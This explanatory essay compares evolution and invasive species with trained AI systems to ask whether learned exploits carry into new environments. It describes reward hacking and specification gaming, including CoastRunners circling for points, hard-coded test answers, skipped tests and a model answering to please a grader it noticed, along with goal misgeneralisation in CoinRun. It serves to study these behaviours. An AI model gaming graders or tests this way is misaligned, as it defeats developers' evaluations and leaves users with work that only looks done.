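A bolder claim is that cells are close to Pareto optimal, meaning that no design could beat them in one respect without doing worse in another. Some of the best support comes from the physicist Jeremy England. He estimated the least heat that a bacterium could give off while copying itself, given its growth rate and durability, and found that *E. coli* gives off less than six times that minimum. A rival that grew as fast and lasted as long could therefore give off less heat, but still more than a sixth as much as *E. coli*.

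Even if cells are Pareto optimal, newcomers could still beat them, because many different designs can be Pareto optimal at once, as a commenter on bhauth's post pointed out. Suppose one bird puts no energy into defence and raises more chicks, while another puts a lot into defence and raises fewer. It may be impossible to improve either bird in one respect without making it worse in another, and which of them does better depends on whether there are snakes. Guam's birds may have been close to the best trade-off for an island without snakes.

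Organisms also compete over things other than energy. Another participant imagined a photosynthetic microbe with a different genetic code, the rules cells use to translate genes into proteins. Viruses rely on the host to translate their genes, so existing viruses could not reproduce in it. The microbe would be no more efficient than its relatives but would escape their diseases. Natural selection would be very unlikely to rewrite a whole genome at once. bhauth replied that variant codes already exist in nature and that people have made others. This weakens the example, though the natural variants mostly change only a few of the rules.

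### The same argument about software

The LessWrong post about already-infected computers applies this reasoning to human systems well beyond infected computers. It argues that if a valuable cryptocurrency had a flaw that machine learning could find, someone would already have built a program to exploit it. So many people and machines examine the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that they should have found any bugs within reach. If it were possible to come close to controlling people's minds over the internet, the world's largest companies would have done it by now.

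In *When AIs Start Hacking*, the security expert Schneier (2021) predicts that AI will find vulnerabilities in "all sorts of social, economic, and political systems" and exploit them with unprecedented speed and scale. He admits to some hyperbole in his picture of AI systems hacking one another while humans become collateral damage, but he thinks the basic prediction doesn't require science-fiction technology.

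The software argument has a weakness that the biological one lacks. A species that starts eating an unused food leaves less for the next arrival, but an attacker who finds a software flaw and keeps it secret leaves it open to anyone else who can find it, until someone repairs it. A commenter who knew the security industry added that someone who can find a flaw can't necessarily fix it for the same cost, and that defenders may lack the best tools or decide not to pay for them.

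The post's author expects every discovered exploit to make software more secure, but the argument holds only if finders report what they find and somebody repairs it. Counting the remaining flaws is a better test than reasoning about how many people have looked for them.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the feeling that nature knows best into a practical test for human enhancements, such as a drug that improves memory beyond its normal healthy level. They ask why, if a proposed enhancement would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of answer that would justify going further.

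The trade-offs that shaped the human brain may have changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that burned more energy could have been a serious handicap, but most people in rich countries could now easily eat the extra calories. Bostrom and Sandberg compare enhancing the brain for new conditions to putting new wheels on a car for icy roads, which takes much less skill than designing the car.

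Evolution's standard of success may also differ from ours, which they call value discordance. A mediocre technician could never design a BMW but could convert one into a crude rain collector, which would be a terrible car but would serve a technician who wanted water. A more familiar example is contraception, which works against leaving descendants but gives people something they want.

Finally, evolution may have faced restrictions that people can get around. A 2023 update of the chapter gives the example of HbC, a variant of the haemoglobin gene. Two copies protect a person against malaria without causing sickle-cell anaemia, but one copy alongside either of the more common variants is a disadvantage. Suppose 1 percent of the gene copies in a population are HbC and people mate at random. About 198 people in 10,000 then have one copy and only 1 has two, so selection acts mostly on the people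 for whom HbC is a disadvantage, and the variant stays rare. A genetic engineer could supply both copies at once.

Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this last kind of answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with the latest technology. An apparent answer can also be incomplete. Sleep saves energy, but it also has other functions that scientists do not understand well, so plentiful food does not show that people can safely take stimulants and sleep less.

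### Applying the test to gaps

The same test works for gaps in an environment with a small change of wording: if this opening pays, why has nobody taken it?

Tree-climbing snakes did not reach Guam until ships carried them across the ocean. Because the ocean had kept them out, a large gap could remain in the island's forests even though predators had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

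CoastRunners is closer to value discordance. Human players could also have circled the lagoon, but people generally play a racing game to win the race. The program was trained only to increase its score, so a route that held little interest for human players brought it a high reward. A system with an unusual objective may find gaps that others ignored because they had no use for them.

Some proposed openings fail the test. One example would be the idea that an engineered alga could take over the oceans by capturing sunlight more efficiently. As bhauth notes, a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae. Where it does, the new alga would gain little from extra sunlight, and unless it also needs less iron, none of the three answers helps. No existing alga has taken this opening, most likely because it doesn't exist.

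The adapted test also shows that the already-searched argument is most convincing for openings that are old, that many organisms could reach by small changes, and that help organisms leave more offspring. A simulator written last month meets none of these conditions, because no population has ever lived in it and exploiting its bugs raises a score instead of the number of offspring. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the history of life about how many bugs the simulator contains, although we may be able to infer a good deal about whether a new microbe could take over the sea.

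### Small steps and whole designs

Another reply, which Yudkowsky (2007) made in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, is that selection searches badly, however long it has had. If a population of a million copies its genes with one error per hundred million letters in each generation, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations ($10^6 \times 10^{-8} = 0.01$). Even a useful mutation may have only a 6 percent chance of spreading to the whole population, since its first few carriers can easily die without passing it on.

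A successful mutation still takes a long time to spread. If it gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of $s$ in a population of size $N$, a common approximation for the number of generations is

$$t \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, that comes to 768 generations. A population of a million would need about 921.

Features that need several genes take even longer to evolve. If gene B helps only when gene A is present, selection barely favours B until A is common. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a case with five genes that help only in combination. If a tenth of the population carries each gene, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, which is too rare for selection to build on, however large the benefit.

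Another participant in the grey goo debates compared this with what a designer does. Suppose a device needs $N$ parts and finding each one takes about $C$ attempts. If nothing works until every part is in place, blind search takes around $C^N$ attempts. A designer who can check the parts separately needs only around $C \times N$. With three parts and a thousand attempts for each, blind search takes around a billion attempts and the designer around three thousand. An engineer can often check a part before the rest exists, by calculation or by testing it alone.

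Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limits of evolving in small steps with the nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat. It runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, covering about fifteen feet. In fish, the corresponding nerve took a direct route to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve grew with them, and rerouting it would have required several changes at once, none of them useful alone. Similarly, the nerves in the vertebrate eye lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, with the nerves behind. One defender of the view that biology is near-optimal argued that the vertebrate eye's arrangement is in fact optimal.

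Others doubt that "optimal" is the right description. In *Is optimization a good metaphor of evolution?*, Brette objects that it is often unclear what evolution is supposed to be optimising, and that its results depend on its history, unlike those of a global search. In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram estimates that there have been about a trillion generations of organisms since life began, which he considers far too few to find the best solution to any problem of significant complexity. He suspects that most features of organisms are solutions that were fairly easy to find and good enough not to be fatal.

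Selection leaves bad designs like the giraffe's nerve in place, but given enough time it also finds things that look out of reach. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a later computer model that makes random changes to simple programs and keeps those that do well by a measure of fitness. Across 100 different sequences of mutations, fitness often stayed level for long periods, but the search did not seem to get permanently stuck. bhauth likewise says that three simultaneous mutations would be no great obstacle compared with some things that have evolved.

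Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as birds can, at more than ten times the speed, and that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. These comparisons show that engineers can achieve things evolution did not. They are weaker evidence about competition in the wild, because an aircraft cannot feed or reproduce itself and depends on factories and refineries. That dependence would matter less for an AI system with its own factories, but such a system would be exploiting the human economy as well as natural ecosystems.

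A system that can reason about an environment has the advantage of design, but the training that produced the system does not necessarily share it. An exploit that needs five unusual actions in a row, with no reward until the last, poses much the same problem for reinforcement learning as the five genes do for selection.

People who say the gaps are already filled would have to show that earlier organisms or people could reach a particular gap, would have profited from it, and would have closed it by using it. Pointing to billions of years of evolution does not show this. Their opponents would have to name a design or strategy that small steps could not reach, and show that it works and would win against the organisms or people already there.

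Yudkowsky and Soares think this last demand is too strict. They argue that a thousand failed designs for flying machines did not make aircraft impossible, because only one design had to succeed. That is a good answer to anyone who claims to have ruled out every route. But bhauth replies that imagining something is possible is very different from seeing how to do it, and that without this difference nobody could predict or plan anything. To exploit a new environment, an AI system would have to be able to find a route, so it isn't enough that one exists.

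### Why exploits might stay contained

The containment argument is about what happens after organisms find new gaps. Its premise is that they keep finding them, but it does not require evolution to be a good searcher.

Part of the answer is that an exploit that works on one target may not work on others. Eric Drexler, an engineer who helped make the idea of grey goo famous, later dismissed the scenario in an article with Chris Phoenix. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they argued that the chemicals in nature are too varied for any replicator to feed on everything. The magazine gives the example of a dandelion and a lion, which differ in chemical make-up. A machine that could digest both would need equipment for each, and a specialist without the extra equipment might outcompete it for either food.

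Rivals and enemies also respond to a successful exploiter, which is a large new resource for anything that can eat or infect it. One participant in the grey goo debates argued that heavily engineered organisms with no natural viruses or predators at first would still have places where they could not thrive, and would presumably acquire enemies eventually. But the same person expected that the organisms could first do a great deal of damage over a period of years, including causing important ecosystems to collapse.

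The LessWrong post makes the corresponding argument about AI. There would be thousands or millions of advanced systems rather than one, each trying to profit at the others' expense. When a social media platform exploits its users too heavily, some leave for a competitor, so the platform has a reason to hold back. Attackers who find software flaws can also earn money by helping to fix them. Its author expects this competition to make new dangers arrive slowly enough for people to adjust.

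Defences use energy, however, so organisms don't guard against everything. Bostrom and Sandberg report that fever raises a person's metabolic rate by 13 percent for each degree Celsius, and that activating the immune system raised the resting metabolic rate of birds by 29 percent. They expect immune activity to have evolved to a level that balances protection against other needs. A species that faces no predators for long enough may save even more energy by losing its defences. These trade-offs can be the best available in normal conditions but leave a serious weakness when a new threat arrives. Companies face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on security.

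Trade-offs may limit the exploiter as well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* says that Kevin Kelly, writing in *Wired*, and the blogger Erik Hoel doubt the danger from superintelligent AI partly because of the constraints on evolved intelligence. The essay replies that many of those constraints come from being an organism and need not apply to intelligence in general. Energy use is a good example. A human brain has to run on what one person can eat, whereas a data centre can draw on a power station. Its operator still has to pay for the electricity, so energy remains a constraint, but a much looser one.

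Competition also does not necessarily protect bystanders. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that different AI systems might compete for the Earth's resources while none of them needed a breathable atmosphere. Each would limit the others' gains, but people could still be harmed. If most of the systems were copies of one model, they might share blind spots and fail to notice what one of them was doing.

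Anyone claiming that exploits will stay contained would have to show that the checks act faster than the damage spreads and that they protect the things people care about. A check that takes many generations to work may keep an ecosystem going but come too late for a bird species that dies out within a few decades. In software, defenders would have to find a flaw, write a repair and persuade people to install it before an attacker could use the flaw.

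## The case that learned exploits stay close to the training environment

How fast defenders have to act depends partly on whether a trained system searches for bugs to exploit. On a third view, the training algorithm does the searching, and the trained system keeps only the specific behaviors that search produced.

*Two notions of a goal* points out that a system with a training cut-off goes on choosing actions after deployment, but nothing adjusts how it chooses them. People never stop learning, so they keep adjusting how they choose while they act. On this account, training left the CoastRunners program with a habit of circling, and the program never looked for an exploit.

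### Organisms and old solutions

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) made a biological version of this argument in *The Past Explains the Present*. They objected to explanations that treat an animal as trying to leave as many descendants as possible in its present circumstances. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, and selection can only have acted on what happened before then. If the animal's behaviour helps it reproduce today, that is because it has mechanisms that helped its ancestors and the present resembles the past in the ways those mechanisms depend on. People mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's because feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking.

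Yudkowsky took the title of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) from a phrase of theirs, and his main example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could have found, and people with plenty to eat still want it. Anyone whose deliberate aim was to spread their genes would not touch a cookie unless they were starving. (Biologists call a setting where a once-useful response does harm an evolutionary trap.)

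One commenter called this a false choice, because a chess program both executes instructions and tries to win. The commenter argued that an organism could likewise maximise its *expected* fitness, even if its expectations are sometimes wrong. Others replied that the theory rules nothing out if even harmful behaviour counts as maximising fitness. The reply seems right for new environments. A creature that pursued descendants would give up sugar once it learned that sugar did harm, but a creature with a taste for sugar might not.

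But evolved creatures aren't necessarily helpless outside their old environment. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes an account in which evolution first gave animals fixed responses, such as growing towards light, and later gave them drives, such as hunger, which they satisfy however they can. Evolution instilled hunger, and people worked out for themselves that opening a fridge would help satisfy it. People also reached the Moon, though selection never favoured rocket engineering. Tooby and Cosmides would answer that even planning relies on categories that ancestral conditions shaped. Those categories may limit which opportunities people notice, but evidently not very tightly.

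The biological argument shows that a product of selection need not pursue what selection favoured, but it doesn't show how far the product's behaviour will extend to new environments. That depends on whether selection produced a fixed response or a drive.

### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the machine-learning version of the argument in 2022. He thinks reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that textbooks often get this wrong by describing a reinforcement-learning agent as trying to maximise reward.

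Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about getting the button pressed.

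Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not eventually produce one that wants reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, and the animals it produced want food and sex.

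The argument has three premises:

- Reward works by strengthening computations that already occur.
- Thoughts about reward are rare when reinforcement learning begins.
- By the time a system understands reward, it has other aims, and it would avoid letting reward overwrite them.

The second premise is doubtful for language models because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. Turner has since said he did not realise this in 2022. He now considers systems that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce such a system spontaneously. Critics add that his original argument covered only one family of training algorithms.

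Turner distinguishes wanting the reward signal from specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers straight into a program. He denies only that training will make wanting reward a system's main motive. A model with no interest in reward could still cut corners on every task, so exploits might carry over to new environments even if Turner is right.

### Pope's objection to the evolutionary comparison

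Turner needs evolution only as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something produces a system that wants it. Quintin Pope, who helped him develop the argument, thinks we can learn very little else about AI from evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while the methods for keeping them on track fail. Pope's reasons also apply to the question of whether AI systems carry learned habits into new environments.

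Evolution shapes a genome, which builds a brain that learns over a lifetime. What the brain learns is lost at death, except for what culture passes on. At two updates a second, Pope's conservative figure, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. AI developers, by contrast, adjust one network directly and keep the result.

A modern person eating ice cream is therefore a poor stand-in for a trained model facing a new task. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs", in which the same kind of learner started from scratch on different data. The modern person has eaten ice cream before, and the brain's reward system has reinforced eating it.

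This objection removes a good example of learned habits staying close to where they were learned, along with one that supports expecting AI to behave like a species in a new habitat. It applies less to animals whose behaviour is mostly inborn, because they learn little in the new habitat and so are closer to a model with fixed parameters.

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an earlier post by Pope, recommends comparing AGI to human learning within a lifetime instead. Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, which builds on that comparison. A 2023 interview with him on the podcast AXRP contrasts ruthless pursuit of one objective with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". If trained systems have desires like these, an exploit learned on coding tests should appear in situations that resemble coding tests and become rarer as the resemblance fades.

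Pope concludes that we should not cite evolution at all when forecasting AI progress once we understand why human abilities took off and see that AI development lacks that mechanism. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", since the same standard would rule out most comparisons. Turner's counterexample, at least, still holds.

Another commenter asked whether long chains of reasoning bring back the two levels, since a model may now take a great many steps on one problem between parameter updates. The reply was that training can act on the content of the reasoning, whereas animals don't pass on what they saw through their genes. The model also keeps what it already knew when it starts the next problem.

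### An agent that ran past its reward

The best-known experiment on this used small networks that had not been trained on text. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The software generates many different levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

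The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

To test whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that the wall was not its goal. The training method also trains a critic, which estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

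A success rate alone would have hidden most of this by making the agent look like a mediocre coin collector. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident, and the small difference could come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

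Varying the coin's position during training greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2 percent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Small amounts of variety weren't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make the region that could hold the cheese quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

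In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to a new environment, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers tested a way to distinguish this from plain incompetence in a simple grid world. They compared how well an agent's path fitted two explanations: that it was heading for a particular square, or that it was following an arbitrary rule for moving. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

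None of this is a new exploit. As Langosco and colleagues note, a system that games a badly specified reward scores highly, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. The CoinRun agent gained nothing by running past the coin, and in training it had collected the coin as its designers wanted. The experiment therefore supports the third view only indirectly. It shows that a trained system can keep its learned behaviour in a new environment even when that behaviour scores poorly, which makes it plausible that a system trained on an exploit would keep repeating it where it no longer works.

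Another of their experiments produced something closer to a drive. An agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in environments with twice as many chests as keys. In environments with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the on-screen display of its inventory.

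### Systems that can read and reason

The main objection to this argument is that language models have read about exploits and can reason about unfamiliar tasks. This lets them consider what their designers are scoring, which the CoinRun network could not do, so they could find exploits that resemble nothing they did in training.

Training still has to make the model inclined to use the exploits it finds, and the third view can accept that this inclination appears only in particular contexts. But working out what a grader will check is also a habit, and almost any task can trigger it. Whether habits stay close to training therefore depends on how abstract they are. Anyone who claims that they do has to name the habit in advance, because otherwise any result would fit the claim.

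The objection refutes the strong version of the view, which says that a trained system can't produce exploits outside the settings where it learned them. A weaker version still holds, which says that being produced by an optimiser is not enough to make a system exploit new gaps. Training must also have given it a flexible drive that exploiting gaps happens to satisfy, or a tendency to work out what the grader rewards.

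### Tricks, drives and the score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model might use a pure trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about its reward, whereas a reward-seeker changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. In one example from the paper, a model had to produce a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing stray data that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

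In training, a model that has learned a set of tricks can behave exactly like one that pursues the score. In a held-out environment, the two behave differently from each other and from a model with a drive, such as a drive to make the tests pass.

| Held-out environment | Set of tricks | Drive to make tests pass | Pursuit of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The familiar gap is present and still pays | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |
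| The setting looks familiar, but the trick no longer works | Repeats the trick and scores badly | Tries another way to pass | Switches to whatever scores |
| There is a gap of a new kind | Misses it | Uses it if it makes the tests pass | Uses it if it raises the score |
| The model believes the grader will penalise the exploit | Carries on | Mostly carries on | Stops |
| The grader ignores the tests and rewards something else | Carries on | Still works on the tests | Drops the tests |

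A test that contains only a loophole the model knows from training can't distinguish between the three, however new the rest of the environment looks. Changing what the model believes about the grader is more informative, because the task stays the same and the change shouldn't affect a fixed trick. Good behaviour is still ambiguous, because either nothing triggered the trick or the model expects the grader to catch the exploit. Real models may also mix all three, and experiments have only begun to measure the proportions.

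If a model has only learned a particular trick, developers can train it away once they have found it. But if the model pursues its score, Højmark and colleagues warn that the same training may only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and that it could go back to the exploit wherever it expects a different grader or no grader.

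## How organisms behave in environments they did not evolve in

For centuries, people have moved plants and animals, deliberately and by accident, to places where they did not evolve. Each introduction resembles testing a trained model on a task that was not in its training. Biologists therefore have a large but untidy body of evidence on whether organisms benefit from unfamiliar surroundings or keep habits that no longer suit them.

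A species is established in a new place once its population there survives without human help. It is invasive if it then spreads widely, though a stricter definition also requires that it do harm. Published success rates differ partly because researchers use different definitions.

### How often newcomers succeed

The usual starting point is the tens rule, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996. About one in ten imported species gets loose in the wild, about one in ten of those establishes itself, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. So of 1,000 species loose in a new country, about 100 would establish themselves and about 10 would become pests. Williamson allowed 5 to 20 percent at each step, so the number of pests could range from two or three to 40.

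Vertebrates do much better than this. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, traced every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent. People had introduced only about 5 percent of these species to the other continent. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those then spread. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found even higher rates for mammals worldwide.

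| Out of 1,000 species introduced | Establish themselves | Go on to spread or become pests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tens rule | 100 | 10 |
| Vertebrates between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | 500 | 250 |
| Birds worldwide (Jeschke) | 500 | 170 |
| Mammals worldwide (Jeschke) | 790 | about 500 |

Amphibians and reptiles also establish more often than the tens rule predicts, with average rates of 67 and 62 percent in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012). *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) collected 74 published tests of the rule and counted any result between 5 and 20 percent as support. Only 28 percent of the tests supported it, though plants and invertebrates fitted it better than vertebrates did.

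Even for plants, 10 percent is usually too low for the last step, from established to harmful. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) reports that 7.2 to 33.8 percent of established foreign plants did harm in the well-sampled places it compared. The average was 17 percent for countries and 25 percent for continents.

*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, lists more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and documented harm from more than 3,500 of them, or close to one in ten. The share ranges from 6 percent of plants to 22 percent of invertebrates. These figures count a species that nobody has studied as harmless, and Roy and colleagues think the number of harmful species is probably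 too low.

### The failures nobody wrote down

Researchers need to count failures to calculate an establishment rate, but failures are easy to miss. A few escaped birds that die in their first winter may leave no trace, whereas naturalists have longer to find a species that survives. Suppose people release 1,000 species and 100 establish themselves. If naturalists record every success but only one in nine failures, their records will contain 100 successes and 100 failures, and the establishment rate will appear to be 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

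In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) conclude that missing records of failed introductions had inflated estimates of both establishment and invasion. Williamson had an interest in the result because he co-authored the tens rule, but researchers studying other animals report the same problem. *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history*, a study of frogs and toads, calls it universal in this kind of comparison and especially bad for accidental releases.

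Estimates of how often bird introductions succeed can vary widely between datasets. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a global set of 1,466 introductions, of which 744 failed and 49 percent succeeded. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (Wang and Liu, 2021) uses a larger set, in which 9,899 of 12,269 introductions succeeded, or 81 percent. The two sets cover different selections of species, so record-keeping may not explain the whole difference.

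A list of garden plants avoids part of the problem because it includes the species that never escaped. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, found that 5.3 percent of 7,866 ornamental species grown in Hawaii had established themselves in the wild and 1.8 percent had become weeds. These figures are not directly comparable with the higher vertebrate figures because they are percentages of imported species, most of which never escaped. The tens rule predicts that 1 percent of imported species establish themselves, so Hawaii's plants established themselves at about five times the predicted rate.

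Measured rates also depend on how long ago species were introduced. Of the 815 species introduced to Hawaii more than 80 years earlier, 31 percent had become established, compared with about 2 percent of later arrivals, some of which may need more time. Australia has 26,242 foreign plant species, according to *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*. About 10 percent of them are invasive now, and botanists expect another 5,907 to become weeds, which would bring the total to about a third. Recent introductions therefore lower the measured rates, although unrecorded failures raise them.

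The true rates for vertebrates are probably lower than the published ones. But for the true rate to be 10 percent when the published rate is 50 percent, eight out of every nine failures would have to be missing from the records. That seems like a lot for mammals and birds that people often released on purpose.

### Why old traits work in new places

Most species that succeed in a new environment do so, at least at first, with traits they already had. The ecologist Daniel Janzen called this ecological fitting in 1985, after studying Santa Rosa National Park in Costa Rica. As Denim and Tweed's *Not the fittest, but the fitted* (2026) recounts, Janzen estimated that the park held 650 species of plants, 250 of birds and 58 of mammals. The vast majority of the species he could observe also lived far beyond the park and had probably originated elsewhere. So the predators and prey he saw together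 there, or the flowers and their pollinators, need not have evolved to suit each other. Each species could have settled wherever its existing traits worked well enough for it to survive.

Agosta, Janz and Brooks use the idea in *How specialists can be generalists* to explain a puzzle about parasites, a group in which they include plant-eating insects. Most of these insects feed on very few kinds of plant, yet they quite often move to unrelated ones. If such a move depended on new abilities, an insect would have to evolve ways to find the plant, recognise it, lay eggs on it, get its young to start feeding, digest the leaves and survive the plant's poisons, all at about the same time. Selection is far too slow to assemble such a combination, so the insect must have been able to use the new plant before it arrived.

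An insect can move to a new host plant in two ways. In resource tracking, the new plant offers the same resource as the old one, such as a chemical that prompts the insect to lay eggs, so hardly anything changes for the insect even if the plant belongs to a different family. Alternatively, the insect may already be able to cope with conditions its ancestors never met. For example, an enzyme that evolved to break down one plant's poison might also break down another's. Agosta and colleagues call this surplus ability "sloppy fitness space". A typical move may involve some of both.

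Resource tracking is like a trained system finding a familiar kind of loophole in a new environment. Sloppy fitness space is closer to using a new kind of loophole, although the organism does not work anything out and just happens to have traits that work there.

The enemy release hypothesis holds that newcomers flourish because they have left their predators, parasites and diseases behind. Jeschke and colleagues found support for it in 54 percent of 106 tests. The novel weapons hypothesis holds that newcomers harm natives with something the natives have never met. It was supported in 74 percent of 23 tests, but all of those tests were on land plants. Support fell over time by 10 percentage points for enemy release and 25 for novel weapons, which may have happened because early studies concentrated on the species where the effect was easiest to see.

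Hypotheses about the destination alone had less support. Only 29 percent of 129 tests supported the idea that ecosystems with more species are better at keeping newcomers out. A newcomer's success seems to depend on how well that species fits that place. Roy and colleagues report that a comb jelly helped bring down the anchovy population in the Black Sea by eating the animals that anchovies feed on. It did nothing comparable in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

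### What cane toads brought to Australia, and what evolved there

The cane toad comes from Central and South America and has poison glands behind its head. In 1935 scientists working for the sugar industry brought about a hundred toads from Hawaii to Queensland, hoping they would eat the beetles damaging the cane. The toads bred well in captivity, and the scientists released their young.

The cane toads brought to Australia to control beetles had little effect on them, but they ate plenty of other insects and spread quickly. They needed no new abilities to do this. Australia has no native toads, so many of its predators had little resistance to toad poison. Snakes, large lizards and quolls (cat-sized marsupial hunters) died after attacking the toads. The poison had evolved in the Americas, where some predators could tolerate it, so it protected the toads better in Australia.

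To see what changed afterwards, it helps to know how an invasion would spread if the animals stayed the same. In the standard model, a small population grows at a rate $r$ and its members wander at random, with $D$ measuring how widely they wander. The edge of the range then advances at a constant speed

$$c = 2\sqrt{rD}$$

Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. The ecologist J. G. Skellam took the square root of the area they occupied, which is proportional to the radius of their range, and plotted it against the year. As *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* recounts, the points lay on a straight line, which means the radius grew at a constant rate. Muskrats are now established in 32 European countries, according to *Introduction, spread, and impacts of invasive alien mammal species in Europe*.

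Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that the toads' invasion front was advancing about five times as fast as it had in the early decades. If $r$ stayed the same, the formula implies that $D$ rose 25-fold, so each toad was covering about five times the distance in the same time. The first toads to reach a new area had longer legs than the ones that came later. Long-legged toads arrive at the front together and so tend to breed with each other, and their young set off from there. This concentrates fast toads at the front even if speed gives them no other advantage.

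The cane toads could also have spread faster because they had reached warmer or more open country. Phillips and colleagues tested this by breeding toads from old and new parts of the range and comparing how far the offspring travelled. Toads with parents from the invasion front dispersed faster, which points to an inherited difference. So the toads arrived with their poison, broad diet and large clutches of eggs, but much of their speed evolved in Australia over several decades.

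The native animals were evolving too. Phillips and Richard Shine found that red-bellied black snakes from areas with toads resisted toad poison better, and were less willing to eat toads, than snakes from areas without them. These differences evolved in fewer than 23 generations.

### When an old response does harm

The toads were an evolutionary trap for the quolls. Attacking a frog-sized animal had usually got them a meal, but now it could kill them. In 2002 Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman described how such traps arise. Animals make decisions using cues that were associated with good results in the past. If the environment changes suddenly, a cue may no longer be associated with those results, but the animals still follow it and so are less likely to survive or have fewer offspring.

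In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a well-known case from Western Australia, where they saw males of a large brown jewel beetle trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. When they put four of the bottles on open ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males in all mounted the bottles. The males stayed until the researchers pulled them off, including one that ants were biting. The beetles ignored a wine bottle, which was a different brown and lacked the beer bottles' band of small glass bumps. These bumps reflect light somewhat as a female's wing cases do.

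Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by the light it reflects. This light is partly polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, here horizontally. Few other things in a natural landscape reflect light this way, so the cue was reliable until people introduced asphalt, black plastic and glass, which also do. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics used this to explain why mayflies lay large numbers of eggs on dry roads, where the eggs die.

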